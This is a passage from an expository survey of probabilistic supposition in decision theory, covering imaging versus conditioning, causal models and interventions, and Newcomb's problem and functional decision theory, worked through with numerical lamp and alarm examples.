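An evidential decision theorist would condition on "I press the switch" instead of "B is on". Suppose the agent gives pressing a probability of 0.2, whatever the state of the lamps. There are four cases: it presses with both lamps on beforehand (0.1) or both off (0.1), or it doesn't press with both on (0.4) or both off (0.4). Conditioning on "I press the switch" leaves the first two cases, with probability 0.5 each. Lamp A is therefore on with probability 0.5, so switching scores 4, as it does with imaging.

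The two methods agree here because pressing carries no news about lamp A. Now suppose that lamp A hums faintly when it is on, and that the hum makes the agent more inclined to press, though the agent can't tell whether it hears anything. It presses with probability 0.3 if A is on and 0.1 if A is off. The methods now rank the options differently:

| Option | Score by conditioning | Score by imaging |
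|---|---|---|
| Press the switch | 6.5 | 4 |
| Leave it alone | 4.375 | 5 |

Conditioning on pressing raises the probability that A is on to 0.15/0.2, or 0.75, while conditioning on not pressing lowers it to 0.35/0.8, or about 0.44. A causal decision theorist will say that the agent is giving up 1 for good news it does nothing to bring about. Newcomb's problem is the best-known decision with this structure. So, as with AGM revision, a better description of the action doesn't help when the choice is evidence.

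### Several closest worlds

Lewis's definition needs a single closest world, which is awkward for chance. If a fair coin shows heads, a world where the agent tosses it and gets tails seems no further away than one where it gets heads again. Gärdenfors's *Imaging and conditionalization* (1982) is the usual source for *general imaging*, which can divide a world's probability among several others. Let T_p(w, v) be the share of w's probability that goes to v. The shares from each world add up to 1, and a world where p is already true keeps everything. Then

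P^p(v) = Σ_w P(w) · T_p(w, v)

If half the probability goes to heads and half to tails, the toss scores 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4. But the agent has to suppose "I toss the coin", because imaging on "the coin shows heads or tails", like updating on it, changes nothing.

The definition doesn't determine the shares. One option is to divide the probability evenly. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, proposed dividing it in proportion to how likely the closest worlds were to begin with. In Eva and Hartmann's example, Ettie thinks dinner will be fish and chips with probability 0.4, tofu and chips with 0.2, and rice and beans with 0.4. She then sees her father peeling potatoes. If the two chip dinners are equally close to the rice dinner, an even split gives fish 0.6 and tofu 0.4. Fish is no longer twice as likely as tofu, although nothing she saw bears on that comparison. Joyce's rule gives 2/3 and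 1/3, which preserves the ratio.

Conditioning gives Ettie the same answer. Joyce's rule always agrees with conditioning if every p-world is equally close to every world where p is false. With that closeness relation, the score for switching in the lamp example is wrong again. Dividing the probability of "neither" evenly between "both" and "only B" gives a score of 6.5. Dividing it in proportion to their prior probabilities sends all of it to "both" and gives a score of 9. Imaging gave the right score earlier only because "only B" was closer to "neither" than "both" was.

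In *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging (Technical Report)*, Rens and Meyer (2017) propose a version of imaging based on expected distance that is general enough to define conditioning as well.

### Actions with probability zero

If the agent is certain that both lamps are off and that it won't press the switch, both "B is on" and "I press the switch" have probability 0, and conditioning on either gives 0/0. Imaging on "B is on" still works, because imaging starts from the worlds the agent considers possible and never divides by the probability of the action. Here it moves all the probability from "neither" to "only B", so switching scores −1.

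Joyce's rule is an exception because it divides by the total prior probability of the closest worlds. An agent that is sure it won't toss the coin assigns probability 0 to every world where it does, so this total is 0. The agent then needs another source for the shares, such as the chance of each result.

An answer can be defined and still be wrong. *A Unifying Framework for Probabilistic Belief Revision*, by Zhuang, Delgrande and colleagues, gives an example in which an agent images on a sentence with probability 0. In terms of the lamps, the agent gives "only A" probability 0.3 and "only B" 0.7, then supposes that the lamps match. The paper's choice of closest worlds sends "only A" to "both" and "only B" to "neither", so lamp A is on with probability 0.3. Sending "only A" to "neither" and "only B" to "both" also changes one lamp each time, but then lamp A is on with probability 0.7. The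 first choice fits someone who sets B to match A, and the second fits someone who sets A to match B. If having lamp A on is worth 10, the first choice gives a score of 3 and the second gives 7, and the definition of imaging allows either.

The usual way to repair conditioning is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. An assignment of this kind is a *Popper function*, after the philosopher Karl Popper. It agrees with the ratio whenever P(p) is positive, and it also obeys the product rule

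P(q ∧ r | p) = P(q | p) · P(r | p ∧ q)

This makes it possible to condition on actions with probability 0, but it hardly constrains the result. If the agent is certain that both lamps are off, its probability for "A is on" given "B is on" can be anything from 0 to 1, so switching can score anything from −1 to 9. AGM has the same gap, since it allows three entrenchment orderings for this case. Zhuang and colleagues also describe a method from Gärdenfors, which picks another probability function Q that gives p a positive probability, then conditions Q on p. The agent still has to choose Q, just as it had to choose a sequence of models in Meulemans and colleagues' method.

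According to *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions* (2000), one can always describe imaging on p as conditioning a Popper function on some proposition that entails p. The lamps fit this pattern, because imaging on "B is on" gave the same answer as conditioning on the more specific "I press B's switch" when pressing provided no evidence. But the theorem also covers any other method of changing beliefs that meets a few minimal requirements, even one that would give bad advice about the lamps, so it can't help the agent decide which proposition to condition on.

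### Conditionals and mixtures

Imaging fits together with the conditionals from the theory of update. In Stalnaker's version of these conditionals, each world has a single closest p-world. The worlds where p > q is true are then exactly those whose probability ends up at a q-world after imaging on p, so

P(p > q) = P^p(q)

In the lamp example, "if B were on, A would be on" is true at "both" and "only A". Its probability is 0.5, which is also the probability of "A is on" after imaging on "B is on".

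This equation avoids Lewis's triviality result. His derivation relied on the conditional's probability falling to 0 once the agent learned that q was false, but an agent that learns that lamp B is off can still be sure that B would come on if it pressed the switch. The equation fails if a world's probability is split between q-worlds and other worlds, as in Leitgeb's example of the chancy button.

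Imaging also preserves *mixtures*. If P is a weighted average of two probability functions, its image is the average of their images, with the same weights:

if P = αP₁ + (1 − α)P₂, then P^p = αP₁^p + (1 − α)P₂^p

Eva and colleagues credit Gärdenfors with the proof and the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the observation that this corresponds to U8. U8 lets an agent update two belief sets separately and keep what the results have in common.

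Conditioning doesn't preserve mixtures, so the result can depend on whether an agent averages probabilities before or after conditioning. Suppose the agent trusts two advisers equally. The first is certain that lamps A and B are both on. The second gives probability 0.9 to neither being on and 0.1 to only B being on. If each adviser conditions on "B is on", the first gives "A is on" probability 1 and the second gives it 0, for an average of 0.5. But if the agent averages their opinions first, "both" has probability 0.5 and "only B" has 0.05, and conditioning then gives "A is on" a probability of 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Conditioning the average gives the first adviser's opinion more weight, because that adviser thought it more likely that B was on.

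That shift is right if the agent has discovered that B is on, but wrong if the agent is working out what would happen if it switched B on, since its own intervention would not be evidence in favor of the first adviser. Imaging gives 0.5 in either order.

### Imaging in causal decision theory

The founders of causal decision theory began with conditionals and arrived at imaging later. Armendt counts four early versions, by Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis, and Sobel, and finds them very much alike in spirit. Gibbard and Harper scored an action a by the probability that each outcome o would follow from it:

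U(a) = Σ_o P(a > o) · V(o)

where V(o) is the value of the outcome. If the conditional is Stalnaker's, this is the same as averaging the outcomes by their imaged probabilities. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong if there is no fact about which outcome an action would produce, using a coin bet that costs $100 and pays $1 on heads. In that case, both "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" have probability 0. Taking the bet then scores 0, as if it were harmless.

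Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981) avoids the problem by using *dependency hypotheses*, each of which specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. If K stands for such a hypothesis,

U(a) = Σ_K P(K) · V(a ∧ K)

In the earlier example where B's switch might also control lamp A, there are three hypotheses about what would happen to A:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Value of pressing |
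|---|---|---|
| A would be on whatever the agent does | 0.5 | 9 |
| A would be on only if the agent pressed | 0.15 | 9 |
| A would be off whatever the agent does | 0.35 | −1 |

Pressing scores 5.5, as before. An evidential decision theorist can use the same formula with P(K | a) in place of P(K). The theories therefore differ only over whether the choice may change the weights of the hypotheses, as it did with the humming lamp.

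Lewis still uses conditioning to find V(a ∧ K), the average value of the worlds where a and K are both true. This value is undefined when a ∧ K has probability 0, so his formula must be supplemented to evaluate actions the agent is certain it won't take. *The Faulty Signal Problem* makes the deeper objection that Lewis, by conditioning, still treats the agent as a producer of evidence, as evidential decision theory does, whereas Sobel's theory uses imaging and treats deliberation as supposing.

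Sobel, and later Joyce, replace P_a in the general definition of U(a) with the image P^a. They also interpret the shares as chances. If x is the share of w's probability that goes to q-worlds, then at w, if the agent did a, q might be true, with a chance of x. For the fair coin, tails gets a share of 0.5 because that is its chance.

When even the chances are unsettled, Joyce requires the imaged probability of q to be at least the agent's expected chance of q, and at most 1 minus its expected chance of not-q. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.8 to the claim that the coin would have an even chance of landing tails, and 0.2 to there being no fact about what its chances would be. The imaged probability of tails can then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the toss can score anything from 3 to 5, although it is worth 1 in any case.

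*Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* proves that the versions all agree given some further assumptions, mainly that there is always a fact about which outcome each action would produce. Each version therefore starts from what outcomes the actions would lead to, or what chances they would give those outcomes. Skyrms disliked relying on conditionals because ordinary ones are ambiguous, and he defined his hypotheses by the factors outside the agent's influence that are causally relevant to the outcome. This makes it clearer where the formula's information comes from, but the agent still has to know which factors those are.

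### From probabilities back to beliefs

Katsuno and Mendelzon described imaging as a probabilistic version of update, and conditioning as a probabilistic version of revision. Eva and colleagues tested this by assuming that an agent believes whatever has probability at least t, for some threshold t above one half. Under a supposition, the agent accepts whatever reaches t after conditioning, or after imaging. They then checked which postulates the results obey.

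Such an agent can violate Closure. With a threshold t of 0.9, it believes of each ticket in a fair hundred-ticket lottery that the ticket will lose, but it doesn't believe that all of them will. So the comparison with AGM requires the agent's beliefs to be consistent and closed under logic. When they are, conditioning obeys all eight AGM postulates if t is either 1 or at most about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio.

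The odd number comes from Preservation. Let k sum up everything the agent believes, and let p be consistent with k. If the agent already believes p, conditioning on p can't lower the probability of k. If it doesn't, P(p) is below t. P(k ∧ p) must be above 1 − t, because otherwise the agent would believe that k and p are not both true, and would therefore believe ¬p. It follows that

P(k | p) > (1 − t)/t

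The right-hand side is at least t when t² + t ≤ 1, which holds up to about 0.618.

Above that threshold, conditioning can make the agent give up a belief that the supposition doesn't contradict. Suppose t is 0.8 and the agent gives "both" probability 0.25, "neither" 0.57 and "only B" 0.18. It believes that the lamps match, because the probability of this is 0.82. After conditioning on "B is on", that probability falls to 0.25/0.43, or about 0.58, so the agent no longer believes that they match. This violates Preservation, but conditioning still leads to the wrong choice. Switching scores about 4.8 under conditioning and 1.5 under imaging, while leaving the switch alone scores 2.5.

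The match at t = 1 is also weaker than it looks. An agent with that threshold gives probability 0 to everything it believes false, so ordinary conditioning is undefined in exactly the cases where AGM needs an entrenchment ordering.

Eva and colleagues show that imaging completely matches Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates at any threshold t, provided the agent's beliefs, including those in Stalnaker conditionals, are consistent and closed under logic. Under this condition, each world the agent leaves open has probability above 1 − t. Imaging moves that probability to the world's closest p-world, so the agent can't rule out that p-world. The open worlds together have probability at least t, so the agent does rule out every world that receives no probability from them. The worlds still open after imaging are therefore the same ones that update gives. Imaging uses the same closeness relation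 as update, so if the relation is wrong for update, it is also wrong for imaging.

The other pairings never match completely. Even with closed beliefs, conditioning can violate U8 at any threshold, and imaging can violate Preservation and its generalisation, Subexpansion. This supports the view that U8 and Preservation mark the main difference between the two kinds of supposition.

Zhuang and colleagues show that imaging and conditioning both obey the six basic AGM postulates, including Preservation. This only seems to conflict with the previous point, because their belief sets contain statements about probabilities. If an agent believes "the probability that B is on is 0.5", "the probability that B is on is 1" contradicts that belief. Preservation therefore applies only when the agent is already certain of what it supposes, so it doesn't require the agent to keep any beliefs in the lamp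 decision.

### Partial suppositions

Sometimes one wants to suppose only that a sentence is more likely than it is. Conditioning has a standard extension for this, *Jeffrey conditioning*, which gives p a new probability e and takes a weighted average of conditioning on p and conditioning on ¬p. The corresponding rule for imaging is *Jeffrey imaging*:

P′(q) = e · P^p(q) + (1 − e) · P^¬p(q)

Eva and Hartmann object that this rule can make someone less confident in a conclusion by making them more confident in premises that entail it. With their numbers applied to the lamps, "both" has probability 0.1, "only B" 0.8, and the other two worlds 0.05 each, so B is on with probability 0.9. Now suppose that the probability of "both" is 0.11. Imaging on "not both" divides the original 0.1 evenly between "only A" and "only B", which raises "only B" to 0.85. The new probability that B is on is 0.11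 + 0.89 × 0.85, or about 0.87, which is lower than before even though "both" is more likely and entails that B is on.

Joyce's proportional shares avoid this result, giving about 0.91. Eva and Hartmann prove that this method fails only under special closeness relations, but in *The Logic of Partial Supposition* (2021) they doubt that the most natural extensions of imaging give a plausible account of partial subjunctive supposition.

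Zhang (2024), in *On the dilemma for partial subjunctive supposition*, partly defends Jeffrey imaging. In the example, supposing that "both" has its actual probability of 0.1 already lowers the probability that B is on to 0.865. Raising the supposed probability of "both" from 0.1 to 0.11 then raises the probability that B is on to 0.8665. So the rule responds to an increase in the right direction, but it is not *conservative*, because supposing that a proposition has the probability it already has changes the agent's other opinions.

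Zhang shows that only Jeffrey conditioning is both conservative and *convex*, meaning that it averages the results of supposing p and supposing ¬p, weighted by the new probabilities of p and ¬p. If the new probability of p equals P(p), a conservative rule must return the original probabilities. At a p-world w, only the first term of the average contributes, so P(p) · P^p(w) = P(w), and P^p is P conditioned on p. A defender of imaging therefore has to give up one of the two properties. One can also give up the preservation of mixtures and treat conditioning as a form of imaging, but preserving mixtures kept the two advisers' weights fixed.

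An agent choosing an action can usually avoid partial supposition. If B's switch works only four times in five, the agent can fully suppose that it tries the switch. It then assigns 0.8 of the probability that both lamps were off to B coming on and 0.2 to B staying off, with lamp A unchanged. These shares now represent the uncertainty, and the agent can set them from what it knows about the switch.

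## Causal models as the source of closeness

An agent that knows how B's switch works can record this in a causal model, which lists what can vary and what each variable depends on. Boutilier objected that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update relies on information that is not readily available. A causal model is a natural source of that information, because people already build such models from experiments, statistics and wiring diagrams.

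### Networks and interventions

A *causal Bayesian network* consists of a graph and some tables of probabilities. Each node in the graph is a variable, such as the state of a lamp, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The *parents* of a variable are those with arrows into it. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and the probability of a world is the product

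P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π_i P(x_i | parents of X_i)

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets X to x. It deletes the arrows into X and removes the factor for X from the product. Worlds where X has another value get probability 0, and the probability tables for the other variables stay the same.

Suppose again that the lamps always match and are equally likely to be on or off. At least three graphs fit these probabilities:

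| What links the lamps | Probability of A on, after learning that B is on | Probability of A on, after do(B = on) | Score of switching on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caretaker works both | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| A's current turns on B | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B's current turns on A | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Leaving the switch alone scores 5, so the agent should press it only if the third graph is right. The rows assign the same probabilities to the four lamp worlds and differ only in their arrows.

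The notation also describes the action more fully than "B is on" does, because do(B = on) includes how the lamp came to be on. An agent that is certain it won't press the switch can still score pressing it, because the intervention deletes the factor for B instead of dividing by it. If B's switch also works a third lamp, the agent needs that lamp's table for the case where B is on, and it can get the table from the wiring even if it thinks this case will never arise.

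### The fire alarm worked through

In the example from Gebharter and colleagues, Alice's graph has arrows from fire to heat and to the alarm. It also has arrows from the alarm to the evacuation and to her colleague Bob hearing the alarm. A fire has probability 0.005. The alarm goes off with probability 0.98 if there is a fire and 0.15 if there isn't, so its overall probability is 0.005 × 0.98 + 0.995 × 0.15, or about 0.154.

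Conditioning on the alarm therefore raises the probability of a fire to 0.0049/0.154, or about 0.032. To suppose the alarm subjunctively, Alice deletes the arrow from fire to alarm, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a fire. She keeps the arrow from the alarm to the evacuation.

The same model covers partial suppositions, such as supposing that the alarm has probability 0.8:

| | Before | Alarm certain, indicative | Alarm certain, subjunctive | Alarm at 0.8, indicative | Alarm at 0.8, subjunctive |
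|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Heat | 0.055 | 0.080 | 0.055 | 0.074 | 0.055 |
| Bob hears it | 0.155 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Evacuation | 0.160 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.786 | 0.786 |

Jeffrey conditioning gives the partial indicative column. For the partial subjunctive one, Gebharter and colleagues propose a new rule: delete the arrows into the alarm, then set its probability to the supposed value e. For any sentence q, this comes to

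P′(q) = e · P(q | do(alarm)) + (1 − e) · P(q | do(no alarm))

They leave open how their rule relates to Jeffrey imaging, which Günther developed in 2018 for learning uncertain conditionals. Their formula has the same form as Jeffrey imaging, with interventions in place of images, so it faces Zhang's dilemma. It is convex, and therefore not conservative. If Alice supposes that the alarm has the probability it already has, every entry in the first column stays the same, but the probability of a fire and an alarm together falls from 0.0049 to about 0.0008. This is reasonable if she imagines someone setting off the alarm at random, since it would then ring as often as before but no longer be a sign of fire.

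To connect their model with general imaging, Gebharter and colleagues move every world's probability to the worlds where the alarm rings, in the proportions that the intervention gives those worlds. The totals are correct, but closeness plays no part, since probability moves even from worlds where the alarm is already ringing. When a caretaker works both lamps, this method moves half the probability of "both" to "only B", as if pressing the switch of a lit lamp might turn off the other one. It also moves half the probability of "neither" to "only B" and the other half to "both", so these two worlds each end up with 0.5, as they should. But if the agent then learned that A is on, it would have to return to the model and calculate new shares.

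Gebharter and colleagues warn against using imaging without a causal model, and say they are not trying to encode a similarity ordering. They argue that general imaging is flexible enough to turn any probability distribution into any other. If the shares came from conditioning on the alarm instead of the intervention, imaging would again raise the probability of a fire to 0.032. They conclude that the shares must track some kind of intervention.

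### Closeness as a shared past

Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, gives a closeness relation that makes imaging agree with intervention. Let X be the variable that the agent sets, Y everything that X affects, and Z everything else. Pearl requires two things:

- The closest worlds to w where X = x are all the ones that agree with w about Z.
- The probability of w goes to these worlds in proportion to their prior probabilities, as in Joyce's rule.

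A world where X has some other value then gives the share P(y | x, z) of its probability to the world (x, y, z). The worlds with the same z and another value of X have total probability P(z) − P(x, z), so (x, y, z) ends up with

P(x, y, z) + P(y | x, z) · [P(z) − P(x, z)] = P(y | x, z) · P(z)

An intervention doesn't change the probability of anything the action can't affect. So two worlds are close, in Pearl's sense, if they agree about everything the action can't affect, whether or not they agree about its effects.

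This explains both stories about Jones's hat. In Tichý's version, the hat depends on the weather, so the fact that he is wearing it doesn't carry over when we suppose the weather is fine. In Veltman's variant, a coin has already landed heads. The weather doesn't affect the coin, so its result carries over, and Jones would be wearing his hat.

However, an intervention doesn't determine how much probability moves from one world to another. Pearl points out that the result would be the same if the probability of worlds with the same past were pooled before being distributed. A network therefore gives the probabilities that imaging should produce, but it doesn't always determine which world is closest to each world.

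*Functional* causal models come closer to doing that. In these models, an equation determines each variable's value from the values of its parents, and only variables without parents have their own probabilities. According to *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024), finding the probability of a statement about interventions is straightforward in a functional model but far from straightforward in a causal Bayesian network, and Beckers has shown that one of Pearl's methods for these networks is incorrect.

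For example, suppose an agent can press a left or a right button, and each lights a lamp with probability 0.5. Both buttons might light the lamp only if a hidden coin lands heads. Or the left button might light it only on heads and the right button only on tails. The causal network is the same in both cases. If the agent presses the left button and the lamp lights, the right button would also have lit it in the first case but not in the second. An agent that is still choosing doesn't need to know which case it is in, because each button has an even chance of lighting the lamp in both.

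### Revision and update from one structure

An agent can also intervene in a model that has ranks instead of probabilities. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1992), in *Rank-based Systems*, joined ranking functions to causal graphs, and they developed the idea further in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (1996). A ranking fits a graph if the rank of each world is a sum, with one term for each variable:

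κ(w) = Σ_i κ(x_i | parents of X_i)

Here κ(x_i | parents of X_i) is how surprising the value x_i is, given the values of X_i's parents. To intervene with do(X = x), the agent rules out the worlds where X has another value and subtracts κ(x | parents of X) from the rank of every remaining world.

Suppose that a caretaker switches both lamps on whenever he comes. The agent gives rank 1 to his having come today. It gives rank 2 to a lamp's being on without him, or off although he came. It therefore believes that he hasn't come and that both lamps are off. The worlds where B is on have these ranks:

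| World | Before | After learning that B is on | After do(B = on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He came, both on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| He came, only B on | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| He didn't come, only B on | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| He didn't come, both on | 4 | 3 | 2 |

If the agent learns that B is on, it concludes that the caretaker came and that A is on too. If it supposes that it switches B on itself, it still believes that the caretaker didn't come and that A is off, so switching B on scores −1. Without the intervention, it would be surprising for B to be on when the caretaker hadn't come. The intervention removes that surprise because the agent's own action explains why B is on.

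The same ranking and graph give both the revision and the update. Goldszmidt and Pearl treat them as a single operation, conditioning. They give lamp B an extra parent, a variable for the agent's action, with the values "switch on", "switch off" and "idle". Revision is then conditioning on an observation, and update is conditioning on the action variable.

They argue that the ranking alone doesn't contain enough information for this. Suppose an agent knows that turning the key normally starts a car, but doesn't if the battery is dead. One standard method builds a ranking by giving each world the lowest rank that these rules allow. The agent then believes that the battery is fine if someone turns the key, but has no opinion about the battery if nobody does. If the agent scored its options by this ranking, it might turn the key to protect the battery. In the causal graph, the key and the battery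 each have an arrow to the car, but there is no arrow between them. In a ranking that fits this graph, turning the key makes no difference to the battery.

The approach also avoids a mistake about when changes happen. If a gun was loaded at noon and is unloaded at six, a rule that changes happen as late as possible implies that the gun stayed loaded until just before six. Goldszmidt and Pearl's method implies only that it became unloaded at some point between noon and six.

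### Actions described with "or"

So far, each intervention has set a variable to a definite value, but an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" doesn't. In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, Pearl (1993) notes that the instruction could mean painting the wall one of those colours whatever colour it is now, or leaving it alone if it is already red or blue. Katsuno and Mendelzon's U2 imposes the second reading. Pearl adopts the first, so that an agent that doesn't know which colour the painter will use considers both outcomes.

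We can leave this unresolved when we use ranks, but not when we use probabilities. In Pearl's later paper, some diners regret their restaurant and wish they had asked the taxi driver for either of the other two in town. One driver in ten always goes to restaurant 3. The other drivers go to restaurant 1 eight times in nine and to restaurant 2 otherwise. The probabilities of going to restaurants 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

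Conditioning on "restaurant 2 or 3" assigns each restaurant a probability of 0.5. Imaging holds the type of driver fixed. Drivers who always choose restaurant 3 still go there, and the others all go to restaurant 2 because restaurant 1 is ruled out, so restaurant 2 gets a probability of 0.9. If a meal is worth 10 at restaurant 2 and nothing at restaurant 3, the request has an expected value of 5 under conditioning and 9 under imaging.

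Pearl shows that using imaging here means assuming a particular policy, in which whoever carries out the instruction keeps their old preferences between the remaining options, though real drivers might not. Without a model of how drivers would choose, he says, one can conclude only that the value of the request lies between the values of the two restaurants, here 0 and 10. This range is the better answer for a decision-maker, because the missing information is about the drivers, and using a closeness relation would only hide that it is missing.

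### Where the logic departs from Lewis's

Galles and Pearl argued in 1998 that causal models without feedback place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's theory. Halpern refined this in 2013, showing that models without feedback correspond to a special class of Lewis's models, but that some models with feedback don't fit Lewis's theory, even when their equations always have exactly one solution. In the same year, Jiji Zhang (not the Zhang who wrote the dilemma) worked out which causal models obey all of Lewis's principles.

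The standard causal semantics covers only conditionals whose "if" clause is a conjunction of simple sentences, as Rosella and Sprenger (2023) explain in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*. Rachael Briggs extended it in 2012 to other "if" clauses, including those with "or", by treating each way of making the clause true as a separate intervention. In the extended logic, unlike in Lewis's, replacing an "if" clause with a logically equivalent one can change whether the conditional is true.

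Suppose lamps A and B are both off and no wire connects them. If B were on, A would still be off. The longer clause "if B were on and A were on, or B were on and A were off" is logically equivalent to "if B were on", but it describes two interventions, one of which switches on A. So under the longer clause, it is no longer true that A would be off.

This violates Extensionality, a postulate of both AGM revision and KM update. An agent choosing between actions has good reason to give it up, because pressing one switch is a different action from setting both, even if the sentences describing the results are equivalent. Briggs's approach also gives the right possibilities for the tossed coin, because supposing "heads or tails" leaves both results open.

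Rosella and Sprenger add probabilities to this approach by averaging over the different interventions, giving more weight to those that change the original model less. This again requires a measure of closeness, but between causal models instead of worlds.

### Whether minimal change still does any work

A critic could say that causal models make the search for a minimal change redundant, because the graph already determines what stays the same when the agent acts.

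Pearl calls an intervention a "mini-surgery", the least change to the model that makes X = x true. He measures similarity by how many mechanisms one has to alter, rather than by how alike two worlds look. This gives the right answer about Nixon's button, that pressing it would have led to nuclear war. To get a world where he presses it and war follows, one has to alter only whatever led to his decision. To get a world where he presses it and nothing happens, one also has to alter the mechanism that launches the missiles, so that world is further away.

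Goldszmidt and Pearl have a similar measure, which compares the sets of simple actions needed to turn one world into another. It also solves the problem of the light with two switches, which Winslett's approach could not solve. Putting the left switch down takes one action and turns the light on. Keeping the light off takes a second action, moving the right switch.

Lorini (2026), in *A Rule-based Modal Framework for Causal Reasoning*, directly connects interventions with belief revision. Lorini's measure of closeness counts only the causal rules that two worlds share and ignores the facts. On this measure, "if p were true, q would be true" holds exactly when q follows from p together with each largest set of the rules that is consistent with p. This applies a known method of revising belief bases to causal rules.

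Suppose one rule is that A is on exactly when the caretaker has come, and another is that B is on exactly when he has come. An agent who supposes "B is on" keeps both rules, since both are consistent with it, and wrongly concludes that A would be on. But Lorini also proves that an intervention corresponds to a different supposition, roughly "if it were a rule that B is on", provided the equations still have a solution after the intervention. In the models the theorem covers, each variable has at most one rule, so the new rule replaces the old one for B. The rule for A survives, but it no longer follows that A would be on.

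Lorini's measure ignores facts, so even if the agent knows that both lamps are off now, it still can't conclude that A would stay *off*. To conclude that, the agent also has to carry over the fact that the caretaker hasn't come. Lorini mentions a mixed measure that takes account of both facts and rules.

The reply to the critic is correct that an intervention is a minimal change, made to a mechanism instead of a fact. But accepting this means conceding most of the objection. When an agent sets B by hand, the description of the action specifies the one mechanism to replace, so the agent doesn't need a principle for choosing the smallest change. AGM needed such a principle because several beliefs could be given up and logic didn't determine which.

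Minimal change has a larger role when an agent acts after observing something. In an example from Pearl, one robot complains that a room is dark, and another tells it to push the switch up. The first replies that the switch is already up, so the second tells it to push the switch down. The second robot has inferred that the switch works upside down, since the room is dark with the switch up. It also assumes that moving the switch won't change how it works. Pearl therefore adds a rule that changes without a cause are surprising. This rule applies minimal change to facts, and the agent needs it because the graph doesn't specify which facts persist through the action.

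This approach depends on having the right mechanisms. If pressing B's switch overloads a circuit that A shares, the graph needs an arrow from B to A, and counting mechanisms will not reveal that it is missing. The choice of variables matters too. If the model's only variables are "the lamps match" and "B is on", and the lamps are certain to match, then do(B = on) keeps them matching whichever way the arrow points, so the agent again expects A to come on. Parikh's relevance condition had the same problem with vocabulary. Here it counts as an error in the model, which omits the caretaker, a common cause of both variables. The agent can discover the error by pressing the switch once while both lamps are off.

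A bad closeness ordering would fail the same test, but correcting it could take much longer than correcting a causal model. In the room with ten light bulbs, the agent would need a separate ordering for each of the 1,024 possible states. If each bulb has its own switch, a causal model needs only ten mechanisms, and what the agent learns about a mechanism in one state applies in every other state.

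## Agents that can predict or prove what they will do

A causal model of the two lamps can leave out how the agent decides, because neither lamp depends on that, but other things may. Someone may already have predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction, and an agent that knows its own program may be able to prove what it will do before it acts.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known problem about prediction is Newcomb's, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, otherwise leaves the box empty, and then goes away.

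Conditioning favours taking one box. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so this option scores 990,000. If it takes both boxes, the million is there with probability 0.01, so this option scores 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

Imaging with the past held fixed favours taking both boxes. If the opaque box is full with probability p, taking it alone has an expected payoff of 1,000,000p and taking both has an expected payoff of 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever p is.

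Imaging doesn't require the agent to hold the past fixed, however. Suppose that the agent takes only the opaque box, which is full. At least two worlds could count as the closest one where it takes both:

| What stays the same | Closest world where the agent takes both | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of the box | The box is full and the prediction was wrong | 1,001,000 |
| The accuracy of the prediction | The box is empty and the prediction was right | 1,000 |

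The rows differ on what it means to change only the action. As with the lamps, counting changes can't decide between them, because the count depends on which sentences are atomic. The first row changes less if the atomic sentences are "the box is full" and "the agent takes both", but the second changes less if "the prediction was right" replaces "the box is full". If an agent images by the second row and gives the prediction a 0.99 probability of being right whatever the agent does, it calculates expected payoffs of 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, the same as it would by conditioning.

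Both orderings satisfy all of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. AGM does give a definite answer if the agent believes that the prediction is right and hasn't decided yet. Preservation then requires the agent to keep that belief when it supposes that it takes both boxes, so it concludes that the opaque box is empty. But a causal decision theorist already rejects Preservation for suppositions about actions, so this argument only restates the disagreement.

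### Changing the output of the decision procedure

Causal decision theorists can use the lamps to argue for taking both boxes. They think holding "the prediction matches the choice" fixed is the same mistake as holding "the lamps match" fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because the predictor got its answer by modelling the agent's reasoning. They compare the predictor and the agent to two calculators adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can expect 7336 on the other, even if the calculators are on opposite sides of the world, because both are computing the same sum.

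Their *functional decision theory* treats an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function from beliefs and goals to actions. The agent asks what would happen if this function had a different output. As *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains, everything that carries out the function then varies together. Let F be the output of the function, and V the value of the outcome. Causal decision theory, in its graphical form, scores an action by intervening on the physical act, and functional decision theory intervenes on F:

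Causal: U(a) = E[V | do(Act = a)]

Functional: U(a) = E[V | do(F = a)]

In Newcomb's problem, F has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. Setting F to "take one box" fills the opaque box with probability 0.99, so taking one box again scores 990,000 and taking both scores 11,000.

Functional decision theory doesn't treat every correlation this way. When a faint hum from lamp A made the agent more inclined to press B's switch, conditioning favoured pressing. The hum doesn't compute the agent's decision, so functional decision theory recommends not pressing, as causal decision theory does. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a lesion that causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Their agent smokes because refraining would not remove the lesion.

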